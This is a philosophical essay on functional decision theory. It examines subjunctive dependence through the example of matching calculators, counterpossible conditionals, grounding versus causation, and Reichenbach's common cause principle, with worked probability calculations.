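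Chalmers concedes that an object containing a reliable clock and a dial would pass the test for every automaton without input. This matters little for calculators, which do take input. An adding machine must show the right answer for whichever numbers someone enters, including all 100 million pairs of numbers of up to four digits, and no rock does that. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the claim, weaker than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of a single run. Even if he is right, a trace is not enough for subjunctive dependence. The rock's "A" and "B" are labels we attached after the event, and they give us no reason to think that the rock would have been in a different state if the automaton's rules had led to a different one.

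MacAskill anticipates part of this reply. He notes that on most accounts of computation a physical process runs very many algorithms at once, and he imagines that some aspect of the US economy happens to match an agent's decision algorithm. If she supposes that her algorithm had a different output, she must then suppose that the economy was different too. Chalmers's test makes such a match much harder to find, since that part of the economy would have to respond as she would to every problem she might face. If it did, it would resemble the calculator in Tokyo, and it would no longer be obvious that she should ignore it.

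Chalmers agrees that most systems implement more than one automaton, which Shagrir treats as a remaining problem for Chalmers's theory. It is less of a problem here, because a calculator that computes sums also computes whether each sum is odd or even, and its display can depend on both functions. The minus sign is harder for Chalmers, because he says there will be further restrictions on how we may read inputs and outputs but does not specify them. His test deals with the rock and the economy, but we still need the argument about simple translations for the foreign calculator.

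### Is the account circular?

Chalmers uses counterfactuals to explain computing a function. The 2017 theory then uses shared functions to support the counterfactual that both displays would have been different if the answer to the sum had been different. The two kinds of counterfactual differ, so this reasoning is not circular. Chalmers's are about things that could happen, such as someone entering 2 + 2 instead, and we can test them by pressing the keys. Unlike Lewis's, they don't require us to compare possible worlds for similarity, because they are only claims that the machine moves lawfully from one state to the next. The counterfactual about the sum requires us to suppose something impossible, and no key press could test it. We can therefore first establish that each machine adds, then use that to support the counterfactual about the sum.

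On this account, the calculators' subjunctive dependence rests on causal facts about each of them, so it would be circular to also explain causal dependence as a kind of subjunctive dependence. The graph reading doesn't require that second explanation, since putting causal arrows in the larger graph only classifies them. Chalmers's conditionals cover what the machine would show if someone entered other numbers, but not what it would show for 6288 and 1048 if those numbers had a different sum.

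The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes an account of implementation, published by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini in 2024, that is based on information and relies less openly on counterfactuals. If a rock warms in the morning sun by one degree at a time, and we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, it seems to implement a device that flips a digit at each step. Anderson and Piccinini require that a physical state carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the digit it stands for. The rock's temperature carries more, since we can tell from it whether this is the first 0 or the second. So the rock is not computing, and we can conclude this without asking what it would have done on a colder day.

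### Does the behaviour depend on the function, or the reverse?

Another objector accepts that calculators compute definite functions but denies that their behaviour depends on those functions. We find out which function describes a machine by looking at what it does, or would do, with each input. The machine's behaviour therefore fixes the function, so the objector concludes that the behaviour cannot depend on it.

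The reply is that the machine's construction determines which function it computes, while arithmetic determines the value of that function for a given input. Given that the Paris calculator adds, what it shows for 6288 + 1048 depends on what those numbers add up to. The objector may answer that this display is one of the outputs that make the machine an adder. But it is the output for only one of 100 million pairs of inputs, and we can leave it out when deciding which function the machine computes. A technician who had inspected the circuits and tried a few thousand other sums would already be confident that the machine adds, and would expect to see 7336. If it showed 7337, she would call that a fault.

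This reply answers the objection for calculators, but it is weaker for people. An engineer who wanted an adder chose circuits that would add, so in a clear sense the function came first. Nobody designed a person's way of deciding to fit a function, and we may have little evidence of which function she computes except her past choices. If her next choice surprises us, we could call it an error or conclude that she had been computing a different function all along.

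### Calculators that make mistakes

Suppose each calculator errs once in a thousand sums, at random and independently of the other. An error changes one of the four digits, and all 36 possible changes are equally likely. Someone who has not done the sum starts out treating every display from 0000 to 9999 as equally likely, so she gives Tokyo a chance of 1 in 10,000 of showing 7336. Then she reads 7336 in Paris:

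P(Tokyo shows 7336 | Paris shows 7336) = 0.999 × 0.999 + 36 × (0.001/36)² ≈ 0.998

The first term covers the case in which both calculators are right, and the second covers the case in which both make the same mistake, which adds only about three in a hundred million. If each calculator erred once in ten sums, the result would be about 0.81. If each erred half the time, it would be about 0.26, still thousands of times higher than her starting probability. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that errors weaken the interdependence without eliminating it.

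Suppose she does the sum herself and gets 7336. She should expect Tokyo to show 7336 with probability 0.999, whatever Paris shows. The sum screens off one display from the other, just as the sky screened off the sprinkler from the rain. Random errors also leave the arrows in the graph unchanged. If the sum had been 7337, each display would have shown 7337 with probability 0.999.

A calculator that shows 7337 every time someone enters 6288 + 1048, and is otherwise correct, could be adding with a fault, or it could be correctly computing a function that differs from addition in one place. To decide which, some philosophers look at the mechanism and others at what its states represent. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, propose looking, where necessary, at what the system is for. A calculator is for adding, so this one has a fault. If the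 Tokyo calculator has the same fault, it will also show 7337 for this sum. Addition cannot explain that agreement, so we would look for a shared design.

Two calculators can also compute the same function with different algorithms, such as adding by columns and counting up. Both displays still depend on addition, but it is less clear how they would change if a single step had come out differently. If 8 + 8 were 17, the machine that adds by columns would write 7, carry 1 and finish with 7337. The one that counts never adds 8 and 8, so it might still show 7336. But 8 + 8 is also the number reached by counting up eight from 8, so the change might affect counting too. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this question by changing the function's output and leaving the steps alone.

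### Near copies

People are rarely exact copies of each other. Suppose that in the game with two players in separate rooms, the other player is the agent's brother, who thinks much as she does but not exactly. To apply the theory, she needs to know whether his decision function would have given a different output if hers had. He will probably cooperate if she does, but this is only a correlation, and an agent who relied on it would be following evidentialism. The theory therefore seems to need a measure of how similar two decision functions are that isn't just how often their outputs agree. Critics doubt that there is a uniquely correct measure.

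One way to answer them is to ask only whether the siblings share the part of the function that matters for this choice. Two thermostats from rival firms may share no circuitry, yet both switch on the heating when a room gets too cold. But we can't narrow the function down as far as we like. A calculator stuck on 7336 gives the same answer as a working one for 6288 + 1048, and we see the difference only when we enter other sums. Similarly, we could change the siblings' problem, for example by raising the reward for defecting, and see whether they switch at the same point. If each simply had a habit of cooperating, neither would switch. This tests more than how often their choices agree, although it leaves open how many changes we would have to try.

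The difficulty is sharper when the other player has matched the agent in every thought up to the moment of choice, and he in fact defects. If she defects too, they were computing the same function, and the theory seems to imply that she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they were computing different functions, and she would have done better to defect. We can resolve this by determining, before the choice, which function each of them computes, based on how they would respond to a range of problems, as we did for the calculator. If they share a function and neither makes an error, his defection is that function's output, and she will defect too. When she supposes that the function's output is "cooperate", she must suppose that he cooperates too, and cannot hold his defection fixed. If chance can make their choices differ at the last moment, they are like the calculators that sometimes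 err.

The agent can allow for her uncertainty about her brother with a probability. Let w be the probability that his move comes from the same function as hers. If it doesn't, he cooperates with probability p whatever she does. With the payoffs from before, cooperating is worth

w × $1,000,000 + (1 − w) × p × $1,000,000

and defecting is worth

$1,000 + (1 − w) × p × $1,000,000

The difference is w × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so she should cooperate if w is above one in a thousand, whatever p is. The advice therefore changes abruptly when w crosses that threshold. In a related argument about predictors, MacAskill finds such jumps implausible, but Demski answers in his comments that every theory that compares expected values has them. If one act is worth 1 and another 0.999, a tiny change can reverse which one is better.

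With these payoffs, she hardly needs to know how similar her brother is to her. But if joint cooperation paid only $2,000 each and a lone defector got $3,000, with the other payoffs unchanged, she should cooperate only if w is above one half. To decide, she would need a reasonably good estimate of w, and nobody has yet given a general method for calculating it.

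## Supposing that a function had given another answer

To claim that both displays depend on the sum 6288 + 1048, we have to suppose that the sum was different, which it could not have been. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" clause could not have been true a counterpossible. Functional decision theory needs counterpossibles whenever an agent supposes that her decision function gave an output it does not give. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

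### Why the standard account does not help

On Lewis's account, "if A were true, C would be true" is true for any C when A is impossible, because no possible world has A without C. In the same way, "every unicorn in Paris is pink" is true because Paris has no unicorns.

In *Grounding Entails Counterpossible Non-Triviality* (2016), Alastair Wilson reports Lewis's reasons for accepting this result. A contradiction entails everything, and it seems that if A entails C, then C would be true if A were. Lewis called these reasons less than decisive. Timothy Williamson defends the result more firmly. He thinks logicians lost centuries by refusing to count generalisations like the one about unicorns as true, and he does not want them to repeat the mistake with conditionals.

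If every counterpossible is true, then had the sum been 7337, the Tokyo calculator would have shown 7337. It would also have shown 7336, and its pink case would have been green. The colour of the case would then depend on the sum just as the display does, so subjunctive dependence would no longer separate what depends on the sum from what doesn't. The same problem arises for the player with an exact twin. For any move her function does not output, it would be true both that her twin would have matched it if the function had output it, and that he would not have.

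Defenders of the standard account can say that some counterpossibles are true and only sound false because of how we use language. That may be right about English, but the player has to rank two moves, and she can't if the conditionals differ only in how natural they sound.

### If 6288 + 1048 were 7337

Suppose the sum were 7337 and the rest of arithmetic were unchanged. By the unchanged rules, the sum is still 7336, so 7336 = 7337. Subtracting 7336 from both sides gives 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides of this by any number shows that the number equals 0, so all numbers are equal.

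Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, consider the same argument starting from 5 + 7 = 13 and reply that it holds too much fixed. They compare it to the case of John, who wore a green jacket for a photograph. If he had worn a blue jacket instead, he would not have been wearing the green one, so it would not follow that blue is green. Similarly, if we suppose that the sum is 7337, we have to stop assuming that it is 7336.

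That is not enough by itself, because 7336 follows from two rules that define addition for whole numbers:

a + 0 = a

a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1

Suppose we keep the second rule, so that raising the second number by one always raises the sum by one. Then 6288 + 1049 is 7338 and 6288 + 1047 is 7336. Continuing down to zero, we get 6288 + 0 = 6289, which breaks the first rule. If we also insist that the order of the numbers makes no difference, every sum comes out one too high, so 2 + 2 is 5. This is strange but consistent, since "add the numbers, then add one" is a valid function.

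Alternatively, we can change this one sum and keep all the others. The second rule then fails in two places. Going from 6288 + 1047 to 6288 + 1048 raises the sum by two, from 7335 to 7337, and the next step does not raise it. This is consistent too, because a function can pair inputs with outputs in any way. Baron and colleagues prefer local changes of this kind. To suppose that 13 has the factors 2 and 6, they replace multiplication with "multiplication*", which differs from it only in giving 13 for 2 × 6. They advise holding fixed as much mathematics as we can without contradiction, and choosing according to our interests if there is more than one way to do that.

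So we have to limit how far the change spreads by choosing which rules to give up, because nothing in arithmetic stops it. For Paris and Tokyo the choice makes no difference, because both displays change to 7337 either way. But suppose someone in Lima has entered 6288 + 1049 into a third calculator. If we change only the sum 6288 + 1048, the Lima display stays at 7337, and if we change all the sums, it becomes 7338. Whether the Lima display depends on the value of 6288 + 1048 has no answer until we say what we are holding fixed.

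The change to the sum also has to affect the screens. Baron and colleagues' main example is the periodical cicada, a North American insect with a life cycle of 13 or 17 years. On one explanation, prime-numbered cycles help it avoid predators that also have cycles. If 13 had the factors 2 and 6, a 13-year cicada would keep meeting predators with two-year and six-year cycles, so it would not have evolved that cycle. If instead 12 had the extra factors 5 and 7, the 13-year cicada would be unaffected. To get these results, Baron and colleagues hold fixed the mapping between numbers and lengths of time in years, so that changing the numbers also changes the years. They can't hold every such mapping fixed, because the numbers in the law of gravity would then change too, and galaxies might never form, which would leave no cicadas.

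They leave it to whoever wants to claim that the conditionals are true to justify keeping one mapping and dropping the others. Decision theorists can't do the same, because they want to find out which things depend on a function, and we have to know that already to use this procedure. For calculators, we can find out by testing which machines add. We then hold fixed that a working adder shows the right answer. If the sum had been 7337 instead of 7336, a working adder would have shown 7337, but a library that happens to own 7336 books would still own 7336.

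### Schwarz's three worries

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He begins with proofs by reductio, in which mathematicians suppose a falsehood, such as that there is a largest prime, and derive a contradiction from it. They accept every conditional they can derive along the way. A functional reasoner might do the same with "my function outputs 'take both boxes'" when her function does not in fact output that. She can then conclude that the second box would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars, and that it would contain a round square.

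The story about the jacket suggests a reply. A reductio keeps the rest of mathematics fixed to show that the supposition is incompatible with it. An agent comparing her options has a different purpose and doesn't have to keep all of it fixed, but she then has to know which parts to give up.

Schwarz worries about a fault that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) had already identified in a forerunner of the 2017 theory. The forerunner's procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and searches for a proof that some option leads to each one. Suppose it must find the best option for a program that always outputs "Low", where High would pay 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Arithmetic proves that the program does not output "Medium", and therefore also proves "if the program outputs 'Medium', the payoff is 3". The procedure may then recommend Medium.

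This fault disappears when the procedure is choosing its own output. If the procedure could prove that it would not choose a certain option, it might then choose that option for the reason just given, which would contradict the proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, the procedure never recommends an option because of such a proof. This argument applies to an agent who has yet to decide, but not to the calculators, since a child can prove that 6288 + 1048 is not 7337.

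Schwarz also doubts that the agent's revised beliefs would obey the laws of probability. If she supposes that the sum is 7337 but remains certain of the two rules for addition, she should also give probability 1 to 7336, because the rules entail it. Her probabilities for two incompatible answers then add up to 2. Yudkowsky and Soares use a theorem of James Joyce's to show that their theory belongs to the expected-utility family, and Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities. If the agent gave up the rules altogether, she might no longer be sure that 0 differs from 1, and then, he says, "all bets are off". Changing a single sum avoids both problems, because it breaks the second rule in only two places.

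Schwarz's remaining worry is that the claim that a function gives a certain output is general, since it is not about any time or place. He thinks we have no good model for supposing such claims, even when they could be true. He asks whether we can suppose that the decision function gave another output for one problem while holding fixed its output for a different problem. If we can't, the theory will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different situation. The Lima calculator raises the same question about addition, and local changes do not answer it, because we have to decide how local to make them.

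### Supposing a different function

A critic could object that we are no longer talking about addition. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* similarly objects that the changes Baron and colleagues propose alter the structure of the numbers, so the conditional is no longer about the natural numbers. Baron and colleagues can reply that 17 would still come between 16 and 18 even if it were not prime, and that we can stipulate that we mean 17. But if the critic is right, supposing that the sum is 7337 means supposing that the machines compute some function other than addition, which is possible.

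Alexander Kocurek develops a solution of this kind in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, a paper from the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium. He favours causal decision theory, but he does not think that counterpossibles refute functional decision theory. The number of planets is eight, and it could have been nine, although eight itself could not have been nine. In the same way, "the agent's decision function" can name the function she actually uses, which could not have had a different output, or it can describe whichever function she would be using. On the second reading, "if her decision function had output 'cooperate'" supposes that she decided in a different way, which is possible.

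The two readings give the same results only under a strong condition. Let δ be the function the agent actually uses, let δ̂ be whichever function she would be using, and read "||" as "on the supposition that". Kocurek's condition is then, in slightly simplified form:

P(δ̂ = δ || δ̂ outputs a) = P(δ̂ = δ || δ outputs a) = 1

Whichever way she supposes the output a, she is certain that she would still be using her actual function. Few people have this certainty. Kocurek suggests that someone might gain it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and that it is more plausible for an artificial agent with access to its own source code.

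Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal and rejected it. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem uses the function d and imagines using f instead. The predictor forecast the output of d. They argue that she can keep the forecast in line with her choice only by imagining that everyone who predicts d predicted as if d behaved like f, and this brings back the impossible supposition.

This argument fails if the predictor studied the agent herself. If she had been using f, he would have studied an agent who used f and made his forecast accordingly. Nothing in this scenario is impossible. Kocurek claims that his reading gives the results functional decision theorists want in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, which both involve a predictor.

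For the calculators, however, imagining a different function does not avoid the problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. If the Paris calculator had computed a function that gave 7337, it would have had different circuits. The Tokyo calculator would have kept its circuits and still shown 7336, so the displays would no longer be linked. If we suppose instead that the function both calculators compute gave 7337, the displays change together, but only because we said "both". We could equally say that if the colour of both cases had been green, both would have been green, even though their colours match by coincidence. Chris_Leong proposes replacing the function with a similar one in every process that is subjunctively linked to it, but that also assumes we already know which processes are linked.

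An agent that knows which program it runs can still suppose that it ran another, just as John can know which jacket he wore and suppose that he wore a different one. Schwarz asks why the theory should hold the agent's knowledge of her decision procedure fixed under every supposition, and thinks she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses differently. This works if the only other party is a predictor who has read the program, so Kocurek's reading is enough for that case. But when two copies of the program play the game with the $1,000,000 prize, and one supposes that it ran a different program, the other would still be running the original, and the argument for cooperating fails. The copy has to suppose that the program they actually share gave a different output, so Yudkowsky and Soares's argument succeeds for copies.

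Chris_Leong also suggests forgetting the answer. Someone who has worked out the sum could treat both 7336 and 7337 as possible. The two displays would then vary together in her estimates, and she would not contradict herself. But she could not tell from this correlation alone that tampering with the Paris screen would leave the Tokyo screen unchanged.

### Two sets of symbols

Where a counterpossible is unavoidable, Kocurek offers a different answer to the worry about probability. A theorist who describes a person with an unusual logic needs two words for "not", one for the theorist's sense and one for the person's. The person can be certain of "A and not A" in their own sense of "not", while the probability of "A and not A" in the theorist's sense is 0. The laws of probability need to hold only in the theorist's language, and they do hold there.

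We can treat the plus sign the same way. While the agent supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 7337, her "+" stands for a slightly different operation that gives this answer. The theorist's "+" still gives 7336, so the two claims are compatible and can both have probability 1. On this view, a counterpossible supposition changes how we interpret some of our words, and we find out what would follow by looking at possible worlds under the new interpretation.

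Baron and colleagues reject the idea that such suppositions are only about words. When they wrote, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, yet mathematicians could suppose that it was true or that it was false. One supposition was impossible, but both seemed to be about the hypothesis itself. The idea also has trouble with the calculators. If "+" had meant something else and nothing more had changed, the screens would still have shown 7336. To reach a world where they show 7337, we have to change the meaning of "sum" while keeping the sentence "each display shows the sum" true. Keeping it true amounts to assuming the dependence we set out to explain. Kocurek grants that only some reinterpretations are reasonable, that these vary with context, and that the problem of counterpossibles therefore "lingers".

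### Impossible worlds

Daniel Nolan, Graham Priest and others have developed a better-known approach, which adds impossible worlds to Lewis's possible ones. A counterpossible is then true if its consequent holds in the closest impossible worlds where its antecedent holds, so it can be false.

The answer depends on which impossible worlds count as closest to ours. In one impossible world the sum is 7337 and both calculators show 7337. In another the sum is 7337 and every screen on Earth shows what it shows now. The second world matches ours in every physical detail, so if closeness means physical resemblance, the displays do not depend on the sum. To get the intended result, that they do depend on it, we have to give more weight to the fact that working calculators show correct answers. As with Kocurek's reinterpretations, we need to know what depends on the sum before we can choose the right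 world.

Nolan also proposed that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. This favours Kocurek's first answer. If we suppose that an agent's decision function gave another output, the possible worlds where she uses a different function are closer than any world where the same function behaves impossibly. Kocurek notes that his condition about certainty violates Nolan's principle.

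### Is the sum a cause?

Structural equations at least make the assumption explicit, since someone has to write down "Paris = Sum". Philosophers have used such equations for grounding, a relation in which one fact holds because of another but was not brought about by it over time. For example, a brick is coloured because it is red, and the set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates does. In 2016 Jonathan Schaffer published a formal model of grounding based on the equations used for causes.

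The example of Socrates is also an argument against the standard account of counterpossibles. If the set exists because he does, and not the other way round, then it should be false that removing the set by an intervention would remove him. But an intervention that removed the set and left Socrates in place would be impossible. Wilson therefore argues that anyone who models grounding with interventions must accept that some counterpossibles are false. One could instead keep the standard account and give up grounding, and Wilson does not try to settle which is right.

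Wilson (2018), in *Metaphysical Causation*, goes further and holds that grounding is a kind of causation. He calls a cause nomological if it works through a law of nature, as when a stone breaks a window, and metaphysical if it does not. Users of causal graphs often require that each variable can be set independently of the others by a possible intervention. Wilson drops this requirement for metaphysical causes and accepts impossible interventions, and one of his models includes a variable for whether 1 + 1 = 3.

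Wilson reverses the 2017 classification, in which subjunctive dependence was the wider relation. He makes causation the wider relation and counts dependence without laws of nature as one kind of causation. Schaffer places causation and grounding side by side under a third relation, directed determination. Part of the disagreement is about words, and Wilson offers "objective explanation" as another name for his widest relation. But he believes in one basic relation, whereas he thinks Schaffer needs two. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say whether their graph contains one basic relation or two. Their decision rule works either way because it treats both kinds of arrow alike.

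Wilson's distinction is hard to apply to the calculators. To classify an arrow, he asks why its equation belongs in the model and whether a full answer has to mention a law of nature. A full answer for "Paris = Sum" would have to mention the laws of electronics. The sum would then be a nomological cause of the display, like the stone that breaks the window, although the sum does not occur at any particular time and nobody could change it. One could split the arrow into an arithmetical part and an electronic part, since Wilson allows mixed chains, as when a cricket ball hits the wicket by the laws of physics and the batsman is then out by the rules of the game. But it is unclear what intermediate fact would connect the sum to the circuits.

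Wilson (2020), in *Classifying Dependencies*, argues that six of the most obvious ways of separating grounding from causation fail. *Grounding is not Causation* takes the opposite side, arguing that the two are distinct. The 2017 vocabulary is more convenient for decision theory because it lets us say that the displays match even though neither causes the other and they have no common cause. On Wilson's usage, the sum itself might be a common cause.

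### Learning the arrows from evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares first sketch an operation called "true", which would revise an agent's probabilities to fit any logical sentence. An agent could use it to estimate, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if there were only finitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. Because it is unclear how to define this operation, they assume that the agent already has a correct graph. They call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false, and people often notice when someone is predicting them.

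The comparison with mathematicians fits an agent better than it fits a calculator. A mathematician exploring an unproved conjecture does not know whether she is supposing something impossible, and an agent who has not yet decided is in much the same position. In the calculator's case, anyone who supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 can check that it is not.

Pearl's methods for discovering causes seem unable to discover an arrow from a sum, because they need variables that vary and 6288 + 1048 always has the same value. If we vary the keys that people press, the displays of two reliable calculators vary with them. But once we know which keys people pressed, the displays have no variation left for another arrow to explain. The displays still correlate for someone who hasn't done the sum, but this correlation comes from her not knowing the answer and would not appear in a table of observed frequencies.

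A method for learning logical arrows would therefore probably need a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that one has not worked out. No satisfactory theory of this kind existed when Soares and Fallenstein wrote. They add that the method would have to recognise, from a molecular description of the world, the same algorithm in two programs written in different languages. It would also have to handle an opponent who copies the agent's move 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, and opponents who rely on a rough model of how the agent decides.

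Kocurek doubts that one graph or ranking of worlds will suit every problem. He suggests that artificial agents could learn by trial which graphs or rankings earn the most in typical situations, though he would prefer a more principled account. An agent could use a different decision function, and trials could give evidence about what would happen then by showing how agents with different functions fare against a predictor. It is less clear how trials could show what would happen if the same function gave another output.

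We can draw the arrows to the Paris and Tokyo displays without a general method, but arrows between mathematical facts are harder to draw. *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2020) uses counterfactuals to model how one mathematical fact explains another, and works through a test case. But we couldn't find out by testing the Lima calculator whether the answer to 6288 + 1049 would have changed along with the answer to 6288 + 1048.

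## Common causes, and the agreement they leave unexplained

Most people would explain the calculators' agreement by their shared past, without mentioning the function they both compute. One factory may have made both, and even calculators from rival firms on Earth owe their existence to many of the same events. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this objection because it could reduce subjunctive dependence to ordinary causal dependence on a common cause. They reply with an example of calculators that humans and aliens invented separately. But most calculators do share a past, so we also need to know whether that past fully explains why they agree.

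### Reichenbach's principle

The standard account of common causes comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* (1956). Hofer-Szabó, in *The Common Cause Principle*, quotes his slogan: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." If both lamps in a room go out at once, for example, we suspect a blown fuse rather than two bulbs burning out together by chance.

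The exact principle is about correlated events. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it, if A and B are positively correlated, then A causes B, or B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both and meets four conditions:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)

P(A | C) > P(A | not C)

P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

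The first two conditions require that C screen off A from B, and that its absence do so too. The last two require that C make each effect more likely. Together they guarantee that A and B correlate, and a little algebra gives the size of the correlation:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.89% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The difference is 0.0441, or 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, which matches the formula.

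When both are ill on the same night, the probability that the food was bad is about 0.88, so they may have fallen ill separately. The principle connects bad food with joint illness in general but does not establish what happened on a particular night.

A factory can be a common cause in this sense. Suppose one batch of chips in ten has a fault that makes 6288 + 1048 come out as 7337, and a shop sells calculators in pairs from the same batch. Each calculator then shows 7337 with probability 1/10, and both show it with probability 1/10, instead of the 1/100 we would expect if the faults were independent. Anyone who knows whether the batch was faulty learns nothing more about one display from the other. A fault at the factory is therefore a good explanation when two calculators give the same wrong answer.

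When two calculators both give the right answer, the factory that made them explains why both work. A phone call between the two users might explain why they entered the same sum. But the factory would have made the same chips whatever the answer was, and the users need not have known the answer when they spoke. The objection therefore depends on whether the displays still correlate for someone who knows all about the factory, the chips and the keys pressed.

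### The Markov condition

Causal graphs rely on a more general version of Reichenbach's principle, called the causal Markov condition. Each variable is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects, once we know the values of its parents, which are the variables with arrows running directly into it. The product of probabilities for the sprinkler graph is another way of writing this condition.

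Reichenbach's principle follows from it. If two variables correlate and neither causes the other, they must have at least one common cause in the graph, and all their common causes taken together screen them off from each other. One common cause alone may not be enough. If the two actors also share a damp dressing room, their illnesses may still correlate on nights when we know the food was bad.

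To see when the condition holds, we can write each variable as a function of its parents and an "error term", which stands for every other influence on it:

X = f(parents of X, error of X)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma showed in 1991 that the Markov condition holds if the error terms are independent. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains how to make them independent. His example is a gene that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. If something else also influences both smoking and cancer, it is part of both error terms, so they correlate. To prevent this, we take the influence out of the error terms and give it its own node, with arrows to smoking and cancer. We do this for every common cause we can find.

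In practice, a leftover correlation is a sign that the graph lacks a node. This rule can't be used to prove Reichenbach's principle, because it assumes that causally unrelated error terms don't correlate, which is much the same claim. Some critics dispute the principle by citing quantities that merely rise together over time. Others describe a 2 kg brick that falls and breaks in two at a point nothing had determined in advance. If one piece weighs 1.2 kg, the other must weigh 0.8 kg, but no earlier event screens off one weight from the other. The brick example requires real chance, which engineers try to minimize when they design calculators.

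### Two sealed envelopes

Yudkowsky applies the rule to a common cause that we can't see. Someone rolls a die and, without telling us the result, puts a copy of it in each of two sealed envelopes. One envelope goes to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place a confederate rolls a fresh die and adds the result to the number in the envelope:

Mongolia = Envelope + fresh roll

Neptune = Envelope + another fresh roll

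Suppose we hear that the total in Mongolia is 10. The fresh roll was at most 6, so the envelope holds at least 4, and the total on Neptune must be at least 5. Before we heard this, Neptune's total had a one in six chance of being below 5, and its average was 7. Its average is now 8.5. We have learned something about Neptune's total from Mongolia's, although nothing that happened in Mongolia affected Neptune.

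If we open an envelope and find a 4, the correlation disappears. Neptune's total is then equally likely to be any number from 5 to 10, whatever the total in Mongolia. A graph containing only the two totals would violate the Markov condition, and adding a node for the original roll removes the violation.

### The product that nobody has worked out

Yudkowsky's next example has the same form but no envelope. Two calculators are about to compute 678 × 987. An inspector has examined every transistor in both and knows as much as she likes about the factory. She has not done the multiplication. She knows only that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and she thinks each equally likely. These are her probabilities for the two displays, with the values they would have if the displays were independent:

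| | Second display: 669186 | Second display: 669168 |
|---|---|---|
| First display: 669186 | Almost 1/2 (independent: 1/4) | Almost 0 (independent: 1/4) |
| First display: 669168 | Almost 0 (independent: 1/4) | Almost 1/2 (independent: 1/4) |

She assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two numbers on either display, but she is nearly certain that the displays will match.

Let X be what the first calculator shows, Y what the second shows, and K everything physical that she knows, including the factory and the state of every circuit. K contains all the common causes in the physical graph. The Markov condition therefore requires, for each of the four pairs of displays,

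P(X and Y | K) = P(X | K) × P(Y | K) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

Her actual probabilities are nowhere near this. With the envelopes, she could have looked for a physical event that she had missed, but here she has missed none. Yudkowsky therefore adds a logical node for the output of the computation 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. If O is this output and o stands for its possible values, then

P(X and Y | K) = sum over o of P(o | K) × P(X | K, o) × P(Y | K, o)

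This gives a probability of 1/2 × 1 × 0 + 1/2 × 0 × 1 = 0 that the first display shows 669186 and the second 669168, and a probability of 1/2 × 1 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 × 0 = 1/2 that both show 669186. If each calculator had a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing the wrong one of the two numbers, each mismatched pair would have a probability of about 0.001. The output of the computation now explains the agreement between the displays, as the number in the envelope explained the agreement in the earlier case.

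Yudkowsky uses bets to show the difference. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the displays differ. The inspector would value it at 50 cents without the logical node, but at about a fifth of a cent with the node and the error rate above. If she trusted the purely physical graph, she would also keep betting at even odds on the second display after seeing the first, and would soon run out of money.

This answers part of the objection about a shared past. The inspector already knows everything about that past, but the correlation remains because she doesn't know the product. Her table would also be the same if different factories had made the calculators, provided she had inspected both.

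### Does the node only represent ignorance?

An objector can reply that P(X | K) is not really 1/2. Barring accidents, the circuits and the keys determine what each calculator will show, so someone who could follow every step would assign probability 1 to each display showing 669186. The joint probability would also be 1, the product of the two individual probabilities, so the displays would be independent. The physical graph would then satisfy the Markov condition without a logical node.

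The inspector could rule out 669168 in a few seconds, because 8 × 7 = 56 and so the product must end in 6. Her table would then have only one cell, although nothing would have changed in either calculator. This might seem to show that the node represented only a gap in her knowledge, not something the displays depend on.

Yudkowsky knows that his argument needs this gap. Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that anyone who is certain of some premises is also certain of everything that follows from them. No real calculator inspector is logically omniscient, and the logical node is a way to represent someone who isn't. That is a good reason to put the node in a graph of her beliefs, but it is less clear whether it belongs in a graph of the world.

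Sjölander's framework makes this objection more precise. He criticizes decision theorists for often failing to say how an agent's subjective probabilities relate to objective ones, citing Levinstein and Soares as an example. In his framework, a population has an objective distribution of error terms, and each agent has a model of that population, which may be wrong. By that standard, the correlation exists only in the inspector's model, since every calculator set to 678 × 987 shows 669186 unless it is faulty.

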